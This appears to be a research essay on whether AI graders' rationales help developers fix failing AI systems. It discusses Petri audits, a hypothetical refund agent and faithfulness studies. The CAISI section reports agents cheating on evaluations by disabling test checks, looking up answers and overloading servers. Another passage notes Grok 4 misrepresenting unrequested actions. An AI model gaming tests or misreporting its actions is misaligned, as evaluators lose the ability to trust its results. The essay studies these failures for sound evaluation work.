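# Do written rationales from AI graders change which mitigations developers choose?

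## From an AI grader's verdict to a developer's fix

An AI grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that judges another AI system's output or the whole transcript of its work. Companies and public evaluators use AI graders because one round of testing can produce thousands of long transcripts, more than their staff could read. The grader's verdict is the score, label or ranking it returns. Most graders can also write a rationale, a few sentences justifying the verdict.

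A developer who learns of a failure from an AI grader will usually make a mitigation, which is a change meant to stop the failure. It might be a new instruction to the model, a filter on its outputs, an edit to the surrounding code or retraining. A root-cause fix is a mitigation that removes the cause of the failure, so related cases that nobody has tested yet also improve. A superficial patch makes the reported case pass without removing the cause.

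A developer learns from the verdict alone that something went wrong and roughly how badly. The rationale adds a reason that the developer could act on. It is an open question whether developers do act on it, and whether their fixes are any better as a result.

### What Petri's judge returns

Petri is an open-source tool that tests language models for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and similar behavior. The AI company Anthropic released it in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

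A Petri audit uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and the auditor turns it into a conversation by writing the system prompt, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls. The target is the model under test, and it sees only what the auditor presents. If the target doesn't misbehave, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. At the end, the judge reads the full transcript, including any abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a set of dimensions. On most dimensions, a higher score is worse. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* currently lists 38 built-in dimensions, up from 36 on an earlier documentation page, *Scorer*.

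Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* works through an example in which the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. In the sample judgment, the target scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy. The rationale is that the target offered encouragement and practical help once the auditor had softened the framing.

The transcript's messages are numbered so that the judge can cite them as evidence. After reading the transcript, the judge gives each dimension a score and a written justification, but the documentation does not specify which it writes first, and the order could matter. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on rewards from graders that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Graders that gave the verdict first produced the best-scoring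 models in 12 of 16 comparisons. In seven of eight settings, their critiques also supported their verdicts more consistently than those of critique-first graders did. But a rationale written after a score cannot have produced it, however well the two agree, although both may come from the same earlier reasoning. The experiment also differs greatly from a developer's use of rationales, since the trained models received only numbers and no person read the critiques.

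Petri's judge also writes a summary of the audit and a list of highlights. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* describes justifications only for dimensions that score above 1, so a developer may get no reason for a clean result, even when the judge has missed a failure. The default viewer described in Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* is a table of scores with the most concerning transcripts at the top, and a developer has to open a transcript to read the judge's reasons.

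### How a rationale could change a fix

Several things have to go right between the judge's text and a better mitigation, and the chain can break at any of them.

The grader's explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the verdict. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful. A grader that defends its verdict with reasons other than those that produced it is giving a post-hoc rationalization. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that irrelevant cues can shift both the verdict and the rationale.

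The reasons also have to point to something a developer can change. Researchers who study explanations of automated decisions have a related test called recourse validity, which checks whether changing what the explanation cites could reverse the decision. "The target seemed evasive" might faithfully explain why the grader gave a score of 7 without identifying anything the developer could edit.

Then the developer has to read the rationale and believe it, ideally to the right degree. A fluent rationale for a mistaken score could encourage over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's judgment when it is wrong. Petri's message numbers partly guard against this, because a developer who doubts a score can check the cited messages.

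Even a faithful, usable and trusted rationale has no effect if the developer would have chosen the same mitigation from the score and transcript alone. This may happen often. In tests that Anthropic published with its *Petri 2.0* (2026), the model Grok 4 stood out for how often it deceived users. The researchers say they found a recurring pattern by reading the transcripts, in which Grok 4 did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. That diagnosis is much more useful to a developer than the score. The researchers may have read the judge's justifications too, but each of those covers one transcript, and the pattern appeared across many.

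A rationale can also help when its stated reason is wrong. If it cites message 14, the developer looks at that message and may see a cause that the grader never mentioned. Any test of rationales has to separate the effect of the citation from the effect of the stated reason.

### A hypothetical case: the refund that never went out

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a support agent that can call a refund tool. When the payment processor times out, the tool returns an empty reply and no error message. The developers audit the agent with Petri and have the auditor simulate the tool with the same failure. A user asks for a refund, and the agent calls the tool, receives the empty reply and tells the user that the money is on its way. The judge gives the agent a 7 for deceiving the user.

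A developer could dispute that score because *Scorer* defines the relevant dimension as intentional deception, and the agent may have mistaken the empty reply for success. But suppose the developer accepts the 7 and reads the rationale.

If the rationale blames the agent's confident, unqualified tone, the obvious mitigation is an instruction to sound less certain. On the next run, the agent writes that the refund "should" arrive soon and the judge lowers the score, but the customer still doesn't get the refund. This patch is superficial because the agent still doesn't detect that the refund failed, and it will make the same mistake in softer language the next time a tool fails silently.

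Suppose the grader instead writes that nothing in the system prompt requires the agent to confirm that an action succeeded before reporting it. The developer will probably add that requirement. It is a better mitigation than a change of tone because it could also apply to cancellations and address changes, though a version that mentions only refunds would be a patch too. Even the general version works only if the agent can tell success from failure. If the refund tool returns an empty reply whether the refund succeeds or fails, the agent must either refuse to confirm any refund or go back to guessing.

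A rationale that cites the empty reply itself directs the developer to the tool's code. The developer makes the tool return an explicit error, so the agent has correct information whenever the payment processor times out. This is the best candidate for a root-cause fix, though it still needs testing. If the agent also glosses over explicit errors, part of the cause is in the model, and changing the tool won't be enough.

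All three rationales could be true descriptions of the same transcript. The rationale about tone could even be the faithful one, if confident wording led the judge to give a 7. So a faithful rationale does not guarantee a good fix.

A developer who judges mitigations by rerunning the audit would also favor the weaker ones. In Petri, the auditor makes up the tool results and no real code runs, so repairing the refund tool changes nothing on a rerun until someone updates the simulation. A new line in the system prompt, however, can lower the score at once.

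### A documented case: CAISI's search for cheating

Few published accounts describe what developers did after reading a grader's output. One of the more detailed comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests AI agents on coding and cybersecurity tasks, and in 2025 it built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In their overview, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it.

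CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive the transcript, a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the original score and information about the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it finds, a reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the confidence scores and reported cases that averaged 5 or more.

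The tool flagged agents that had looked up published answers to hacking challenges, copied from newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair, or disabled a check in the code so that the tests would pass. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a specific software flaw, some agents overloaded the server instead. Successful cheating of this kind appeared in at least 4.8% of that benchmark's logs. On the other benchmarks, successful cheating appeared in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of logs.

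People at CAISI checked every successful case the tool reported, though they acknowledge that it may have missed others. They also used human review to improve the tool as they built it. They started with reviewers that were meant to flag too much, then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the rubric, paying particular attention to cases where the three models disagreed.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* then lists what changed:

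- Coding tests now run fully offline. Cybersecurity tests allow only package installation and a list of approved sites.
- CAISI rewrote ambiguous task rules. The old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up extra details about the vulnerability. The new one lets them download and inspect the source code but forbids looking up analyses or exploit code.
- A new rule states that causing the required outcome without exploiting the intended flaw counts as a failure.
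- CAISI is working to adopt an updated version of CVE-Bench whose developers have closed several loopholes.

Cutting off the internet removes a whole class of shortcuts, including ones that no agent has tried yet, whereas a rule in the prompt leaves the shortcut available and depends on the agent to obey. CAISI recommends that evaluators back such rules with transcript review. The rewritten rules also led the review tool to raise fewer false alarms.

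The contribution of the written justifications is harder to determine. CAISI's later post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, describes using the tools as a whole to find and fix cheating. The earlier write-up singles out the message numbers as useful to human reviewers and does not say whether the justifications influenced any fix. A person who opened a flagged transcript and saw an agent download the answer would have had a clear reason to restrict internet access without reading a justification. In this case, real AI graders wrote the justifications and real practitioners acted on the results. But the practitioners were repairing the tests, not the models that had cheated, and nobody worked from the scores alone for comparison.

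### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would give developers a failing AI system and vary only what they receive from the grader. The experimenters would plant the faults themselves, so that they know the true cause of each failure. Every developer would get the transcript, as developers normally do, and chance would decide what came with it:

- the score alone;
- the score with a rationale that names the true cause;
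- the score with a rationale that names a false cause, or with irrelevant text of the same length.

The false and irrelevant texts are needed because comparing a rationale with no rationale could mislead. Developers might do better with a rationale only because extra text makes them spend longer on the transcript. If irrelevant text helps as much as the true cause, the benefit doesn't come from the rationale's content. If developers given a false cause do worse than those given only the score, they are relying too much on the grader. Every group should see the same message citations, or no group should see any. Otherwise, a benefit from being pointed to the right messages could be mistaken for a benefit from being given the right reason.

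Developers would then choose and build a mitigation, and the experimenters would record what kind it was. The main outcome would be the failure rate on cases the developers had never seen. For the refund agent, these would include other tools that fail silently, as well as tools that work normally, to catch an agent that has stopped confirming anything. F(score), F(true) and F(false) are the failure rates on unseen cases in the three groups. The benefit of a correct rationale is F(score) − F(true), and the harm from a wrong one is F(false) − F(score). A mitigation is a superficial patch if the agent passes the reported case but its failure rate on related unseen cases stays high.

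The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of developers find a root-cause fix from the score alone and 60% find one with a correct rationale. Detecting that difference with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 95 developers in each group if each repairs one fault. The study would need fewer developers if each repaired several.

Searches for an experiment of this kind found none, including when they were repeated in December 2026. The repeat was brief, so it may have missed a study that uses a different name for the idea.

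The closest study is *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose participants, task and grader text all resemble those in the question. Eight people at one company repaired faulty workflows made up of several AI agents by editing the agents' configurations. They used one tool that showed a flowchart of the run along with an AI grader's scores and rationales, which they could open by clicking an icon, and compared it with raw logs and a commercial monitoring dashboard. Participants rated the first tool more highly and said it made failures easier to locate. But that tool combined the rationales with the scores, the flowchart and a feedback panel, so the effect of the rationales alone is unknown. The ratings also don't measure whether the repairs held up.

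In *More than a Judge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 20 software testers revised their bug reports and test cases after feedback from AI graders. The revised reports scored higher, and testers who had already received feedback wrote better first drafts on a new application than testers who had not. This is evidence that people act on AI graders' written feedback and apply some of it to later work. But the study compared feedback with no feedback, and no group saw only a score. The same grading system also gave both the feedback and the scores, so some of the gain may come from testers learning what scores well. The testers were also improving their own writing rather than an AI system.

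*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the text, but it uses a prompt optimizer instead of a human developer. A prompt optimizer is a program in which a language model rewrites a system's instructions after reading feedback on its outputs. Here, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote an AI grader's instructions over five rounds. In one condition, it worked only from data on the grader's results. In another, it worked from the grader's own account of how it had been judging, with only a summary of the grader's accuracy.

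## Whether graders' explanations give the reasons behind their verdicts

Like that prompt optimizer, a developer who reads a rationale relies on the grader's own account of how it reached its verdict. A grader's reasons are hard to read from its internal workings, so most tests of faithfulness use only its inputs and outputs. Researchers change a detail in the prompt that shouldn't affect the verdict, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail. They developed this method on models answering exam questions and only later applied it to graders.

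### Hints that change an answer

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researcher then reads the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. If that text gives arguments for C but doesn't mention the professor, it is at best an incomplete explanation, because the same arguments were available when the model chose a different answer without the hint.

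Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that cues such as a suggested answer changed what models answered, though the models' reasoning didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so a developer can't assume that a more detailed explanation is more faithful.

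Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reviews both experiments and tests the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. This difference matters more for anyone who reads graders' rationales, because a developer usually sees the finished justification, which is closer to the final answer. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it, although a final answer is also shorter and has less room for everything that mattered.

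Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a related objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can describe everything that happens inside a model. To test this, they sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance approached 90% for one small model after 16 tries but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra tries barely raised it.

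The objection is fair for a grader's two-sentence justification, which has to leave things out. But a developer normally reads one rationale, not 16, and can't act on a factor that it omits. A rationale that lists three of the four problems behind a verdict still gives the developer plenty to work with, unless the missing problem was the decisive one. In that case, the developer may fix the other three and see no change in the score.

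### Text inserted into the reasoning

A model might omit a hint from its explanation because it never treated the hint as a reason. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, addressed this possibility by writing the reason into the model's own chain of thought. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which one item almost always appeared. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning telling the model to leave that item out. Some sentences gave extreme reasons (avoid Einstein because he is human and "I hate human"), and others gave plausible ones (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name). Afterward, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

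The insertions worked. Without them, the expected item appeared on more than 99% of lists. With them, it appeared on fewer than 15% of the lists from two Qwen models and on 26% to 44% of those from DeepSeek-R1. When asked about the omission, the models gave the inserted reason only some of the time:

| Model | Gave the extreme reason | Gave the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
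| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In the other cases, the models usually gave a respectable-sounding reason unrelated to the insertion, such as representing a range of fields. This is a fairly clear case of post-hoc rationalization, because the researchers knew that the insertion had caused the omission.

The results for plausible reasons are the better guide to grading. Developers train models not to express hatred of humanity, so a model that won't repeat a hateful reason might still report an ordinary one accurately, as Qwen3-235B mostly did. DeepSeek-R1's figures may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question when an answer changed, but elsewhere they count it for all 30,000 lists written after an insertion. DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item on 44% of its lists after a plausible insertion, so it had no omission to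 explain in those lists. If the total includes them, the model may have given the true reason for up to about 63% of its real omissions. The same correction would raise the figure for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

### Graders shown irrelevant labels

These models were not acting as graders, but Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six AI graders in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Each grader compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt gave each text a made-up label, such as a date of 1950 for the first and 2025 for the second. The grader had to give its choice and then a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

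The study compares how much the labels shifted the verdicts with how often the written reasons mentioned the labels. It measures the shift as the difference between how often a grader picked the first text under one labeling and how often it picked that same text when the labels were swapped. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so the true number of changed verdicts could be higher.

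Labeling a text as recent moved GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories moved by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. On the factual questions, 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned the date, but its choices still moved by 32 points. The labels had more effect on average when the graders judged stories, and the reasons mentioned them less often. Judging whether an AI system was evasive or manipulative is probably more like judging a story than checking a fact.

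Graders can omit something that had a large effect on their verdicts, and they can also cite something that had little or no effect. When the labels gave the writers' ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its choices moved by only 3 points. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in 25%, and its choices showed no net movement. A developer who believed those reasons would try to remove an ethnic bias that barely appeared in the verdicts.

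The graders in this study are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. The labels were also more conspicuous than most irrelevant details in a real transcript. Still, the study is closer to a developer's situation than the exam questions are, because real graders gave reasons for real comparisons, though no developer read those reasons or changed anything because of them.

### The five label conditions

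*Faithful or Fabricated?* has a more elaborate design. Five small open-weight graders compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a grader had little reason to prefer either. In a check of 100 pairs, one person called 94 of them ties and another called 92. Each grader saw the pairs under five conditions:

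- **No label.** The grader saw only the document and the two summaries.
- **True label.** The prompt described candidate 1 as the work of a language model and candidate 2 as the work of a traditional program that extracts sentences. (Where a language model had written both, this was false of candidate 2.)
- **Swapped label.** The two descriptions changed places.
- **Uninformative badge.** The prompt attached a credible-looking badge that carried no information about quality.
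- **Swapped, then corrected.** The grader judged the pair under swapped labels, learned the true ones and judged again.

The study measures verdicts and explanations separately. For verdicts, it takes the no-label condition as the starting point and calculates what share of any movement went toward the side that the label favored:

share = toward the label ÷ (toward the label + away from it + into ties)

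The analysis of explanations covers only cases where the verdict stayed the same. It measures how much the wording drifted from the explanation written without labels, and whether that wording resembled a description of the favored label more than a description of the other one. Holding the verdict fixed is a good idea, because an explanation has to change when the verdict does.

The abstract reports "substantial cue-anchored rationalization", meaning that verdicts and explanations followed the labels. The main text, however, reports almost no anchoring under swapped labels for graders that gave a verdict directly. The raw counts in the appendix help explain the difference. They show how often each of those graders chose candidate 1 in 1,000 comparisons, and the last column shows how often it changed its verdict after the correction:

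| Grader | No label | True label | Swapped label | Badge | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Verdicts shifted 26 to 49 percentage points toward candidate 1 under swapped labels. The score was still near zero because the measure counts only shifts toward candidate 2, the side that the swapped label favored.

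The direction of the shift is a problem for the study's interpretation. If graders preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, swapping the labels should have reversed their choices, but Mistral-7B chose candidate 1 every time under both labelings. Showing any label seems to have pushed most graders toward candidate 1. It isn't clear why, since the researchers randomized the order of the summaries. The appendix also contains a second breakdown of the swapped-label results that contradicts the counts, with verdicts moving 21 to 25 points toward candidate 2.

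The corrections had a large effect too, with graders changing 76% to 85% of their verdicts. But the study has no condition in which a grader gets a second message that corrects nothing, so some of those changes may come from being asked twice.

The evidence that graders rewrote their explanations while keeping the same verdict is weak. The study reports a drift of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would suggest almost complete rewriting. Its formula subtracts the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts from 1 and halves the result, so a drift of 0.75 would require a similarity of −0.5. That would be very strange for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences, the same measure gave direct-verdict graders a more believable 0.14 to 0.18. The larger figures might be the share of explanations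 that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

Each explanation scored 1 if it was closer to the favored label's description and 0 if it was closer to the other label's. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.10 for the rest, so even Mistral-7B's explanations resembled the other label slightly more often. It is hard to tell whether the labels changed the language at all without the same figure for explanations written with no label in view.

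So the abstract is right that irrelevant information disturbed the verdicts a great deal, but the figures don't establish that the verdicts followed the content of the labels, and they provide little evidence about whether the explanations did. Still, Mistral-7B went from choosing candidate 1 in 550 cases to choosing it in all 1,000 while the summaries stayed the same. In at least 450 of those cases, a rationale that praises candidate 1's clarity or completeness can't give the full reason for the verdict, because the summary was just as clear and complete when the grader didn't choose it.

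### Evidence first, then the score

The same study tests two ways to make graders more stable. One gives the grader a list of criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) to consider before it decides. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, the grader first writes notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and isn't allowed to give a verdict yet. The protocol then locks the notes, and the grader scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only those notes. The scores determine the ranking, and the final justification has to refer to the locked notes.

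Criteria alone helped only when graders couldn't see labels. Without labels, graders that worked from criteria declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases, much closer to the human answer than direct-verdict graders, which never declared one. With true or swapped labels, they declared ties in only 7% to 22% of cases and mostly chose candidate 1 in the rest. They were also more easily swayed than direct-verdict graders when the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more confident. This matters for safety graders, which usually work from a rubric, because a rubric can give a grader more ways to justify a preference it already has.

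Evidence-first graders declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases without labels and in almost the same share with labels. Under true labels, their choices moved toward the favored side by at most one percentage point. After a correction, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, while graders using the other two methods changed at least 76%.

Those improvements are large, but nearly all the pairs deserved a tie, so a protocol that makes graders cautious will score well whether or not it makes them more perceptive. In another test, graders almost always chose language-model summaries over much worse extractive ones, but the paper doesn't specify which protocol they used. It also reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

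Writing the evidence first doesn't guarantee that the evidence determined the score. A grader that already favors one side can collect notes that support it, and the grader still sees the summaries and their labels in the later steps. The researchers didn't test this directly by editing the locked notes and checking whether the scores changed accordingly. Zhang and colleagues found that verdict-first graders were usually better for training small models. The two findings are compatible because Zhang's experiment measured how useful the verdicts were as rewards, while this one measured whether verdicts stayed the same when they should.

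For a developer, the practical benefit may be that quoted evidence is easier to check, as with Petri's message numbers.

### Whether toxicity explanations hold together

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, study a task closer to safety grading than choosing between two summaries is. They asked three Llama models and one Ministral model whether texts from five datasets were toxic, and why. Then they questioned each model about its reasons.

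The researchers first showed the model its full list of reasons and asked whether the list was enough to justify its verdict, or whether the model needed something more from the text or from outside knowledge. They then tested the reasons individually. For a text that the model had called toxic, they showed it one reason at a time and asked whether that reason alone justified the verdict. The expected answer was yes, on the principle that a single violation makes a text toxic. For a text that the model had called safe, they removed one reason and asked whether the rest were enough. The expected answer was no, because a text is safe only if nothing in it is harmful.

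Six scores summarize the results. Two describe the original reasons (how relevant and confident they were, and how varied), two describe any reasons the model added when questioned, and two describe how well individual reasons held up. The score for whether one reason is sufficient is

RS = w × C × (1 − I)

where w is 1 if the model accepts that the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it rejects it. C is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. I is higher when the model goes on to add confident new reasons, which suggests that the first one wasn't enough after all.

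The largest model, Llama 3.3-70B, confirmed its full list of reasons more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B was less consistent. It rated its list sufficient in roughly 40% to 60% of cases but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B rated its original list sufficient only three times across all the datasets.

Individual reasons scored poorly. The average sufficiency score was about 0.36 for Llama 3.1-8B and about 0.1 or lower for the other models, including the 70B model. Ministral-8B scored best at recognizing that every reason for a safe verdict was necessary, but mostly because it tended to answer that more reasons were needed regardless of the text.

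These results are evidence of inconsistency, which is different from unfaithfulness. A model could invent a reason and then answer questions about it consistently, or give its real reason and then answer inconsistently. Some of the low scores come from the two weakest models, which often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question. The standard is also debatable, because three mildly insulting phrases might make a message toxic together when none would alone. A model would then be right to judge each one insufficient.

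The weakness still matters to a developer questioning a grader about its verdict. Suppose a grader flags a reply for a slur and a threat. If either is enough, removing the slur won't change the verdict, and the developer needs to know that before choosing a mitigation. None of the four models could reliably identify whether one reason alone was enough, although all are much weaker than the best current graders. No developer used the explanations here either.

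### Explanations that help readers predict a model

All of these tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this approach misses much of what explanations are good for, and that tests built on models' mistakes will show less as the models improve. They propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next.

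They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases from seven datasets, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might quit. Each model answered yes or no (or, for moral dilemmas, chose what to do) and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. It did this once with only the original answer and once with the explanation as well. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

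gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% of the time with them, the explanations remove 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a grader's own rationale contains some information about its judging that another model couldn't work out from the case and the verdict.

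But in about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a self-driving car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who accepted the stated principle would have predicted the opposite.

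The predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. People seem to have gained much more confidence than accuracy, a problem discussed for AI judgments in general in a later section.

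In that study, people tended to predict well when the explanation stated a criterion and the next question depended on the same criterion. They struggled when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. If the same holds for graders, a developer should be able to predict the next verdict better from "the agent reported success after an empty tool reply" than from "the agent was misleading", provided the grader really applies that criterion.

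### Which kind of accuracy a developer needs

A rationale can be accurate about the grader's reasons or about the system it judged. The experiments in this section mostly test whether rationales are accurate about the grader's reasons. They show that graders and other models often leave out influences on their answers, and sometimes substitute reasons that had little to do with the outcome. These substitutes can still be true of the transcript. For example, a grader might prefer a story because of its label but justify the choice by pointing to a plot hole in the other story. If the plot hole is there, the writer should fix it whatever caused the verdict.

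In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes three things a model might do with a human decision: predict it, write a plausible rationale for it, and explain what produced it. Each needs its own evidence. The same applies to AI graders, because a rationale can help someone predict a grader's verdicts without identifying the fault in the system under test.

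To choose a root-cause fix, a developer mainly needs the second kind of accuracy. The rationale has to describe a real flaw and, ideally, what produced it. In the refund example, a grader that reacted to the agent's confident tone might instead cite the missing requirement to confirm that an action had succeeded. That rationale would be unfaithful, yet it would point to a better mitigation than the faithful one. (A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a working repair, as the next section shows.)

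The first kind of accuracy matters when the developer tests the repair. Suppose the tool can now report failures and the developer adds the missing requirement, so the agent confidently and correctly tells the customer that the refund failed. If the grader was reacting to the agent's confident tone, it might still give a high score, and the developer might discard a good fix. With a faithful rationale, the developer would have known that the score depended on tone.

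Developers also need faithful rationales when they want to repair the grader itself. Reasons that never mention the date don't help a developer remove a bias toward recent text. In that case, testing the grader directly is safer than asking it for its reasons. A developer can change only one detail of the transcript, such as the agent's tone, and run the grader again several times. If the score falls, the tone affected it, whether or not the rationale mentioned tone.

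## True explanations that lead to fixes that fail

A rationale can describe a flaw correctly and still lead to a repair that doesn't work, because the failure may have a second cause that the rationale leaves out. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact makes it ineligible under the federal rules.

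Arunkumar gave the rules and the application to the language model Gemma-4-12B and asked it to explain the refusal. The model wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again, this time for owning a home.

This explanation would pass most checks on explanations. Its stated reason is true and did bar the family, so it would do well on a test of faithfulness to the rules. A reader could also use it to predict the refusal.

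The problem is older than language models. Companies in the US have long had to give consumers reasons for adverse decisions, and they often list the factors that most affected a statistical model's output. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses the phrase "reasons without recourse" for listed factors that a person could change without ever getting approval. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) made a related complaint about explanations that describe how a person's situation would have to differ for a better outcome, but not how the person could bring about that change.

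### Recourse validity

Recourse validity is the property that the housing explanation lacks. To define it exactly, let D be the rule system, which takes a case and returns ALLOW or DENY. A case x is a list of facts. Some of those facts describe the request itself, such as which grant a student is applying for, and they have to stay fixed because asking for something else doesn't count as a remedy. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites as reasons, without any that describe the request. Then

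RV = 1 if some case y differs from x only in the facts in Δ and D(y) = ALLOW; otherwise RV = 0.

In the housing example, Δ contains only the family's assets. Every case that differs from the application only in assets still includes the home, so D refuses all of them and RV is 0. If the explanation had also cited the home, y could be a family with few assets and no home, and RV would be 1.

The definition is generous because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change. A model could also pass every time by citing every fact that the applicant can change. Arunkumar therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason for the refusal.

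### Why an explanation has to touch every reason

Here, a reason is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. Owning a suitable home is a reason with one fact. Under the food assistance rules, being in higher education at least half-time and not qualifying for a student exemption together form a reason with two facts.

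According to Arunkumar's proposition, an explanation has recourse validity if and only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The proof is short when there are two reasons.

Suppose the explanation cites a fact from A and none from B. However the applicant changes the cited facts, everything in B stays the same and still guarantees a refusal.

Now suppose the explanation cites a fact from each of A and B, the only reasons for the refusal. Then some change to the cited facts must work. If none did, the remaining facts would guarantee a refusal by themselves, so they would have to contain all of A or all of B. They can't, because the explanation cites part of each.

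The same argument holds for any number of reasons. It also shows that one correct reason is enough only when it shares a changeable fact with every other reason. Arunkumar presents the proposition as a restatement of a known result about diagnosis and formal explanation. The proposition is useful in practice because anyone with the rules can work out when a single true reason will not be enough, before a model has written anything.

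### Seven rule systems and 20 models

Arunkumar tested the prediction on seven rule systems. Two control access to documents and code repositories, two determine which software containers may run on a computing cluster, and three determine who is eligible for food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. Arunkumar turned each into a program that uses five to ten facts. These programs are small enough to run on every possible case, which gives the exact reasons for every refusal.

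In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by addressing just one. The exception was the code repository policy, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role and addressing any one of them was enough. Refusals with several reasons were also common among the possible cases. Under the food assistance rules, they made up 2,176 of 3,108 refusals, though the share may differ among real applicants, who aren't spread evenly over the possible cases.

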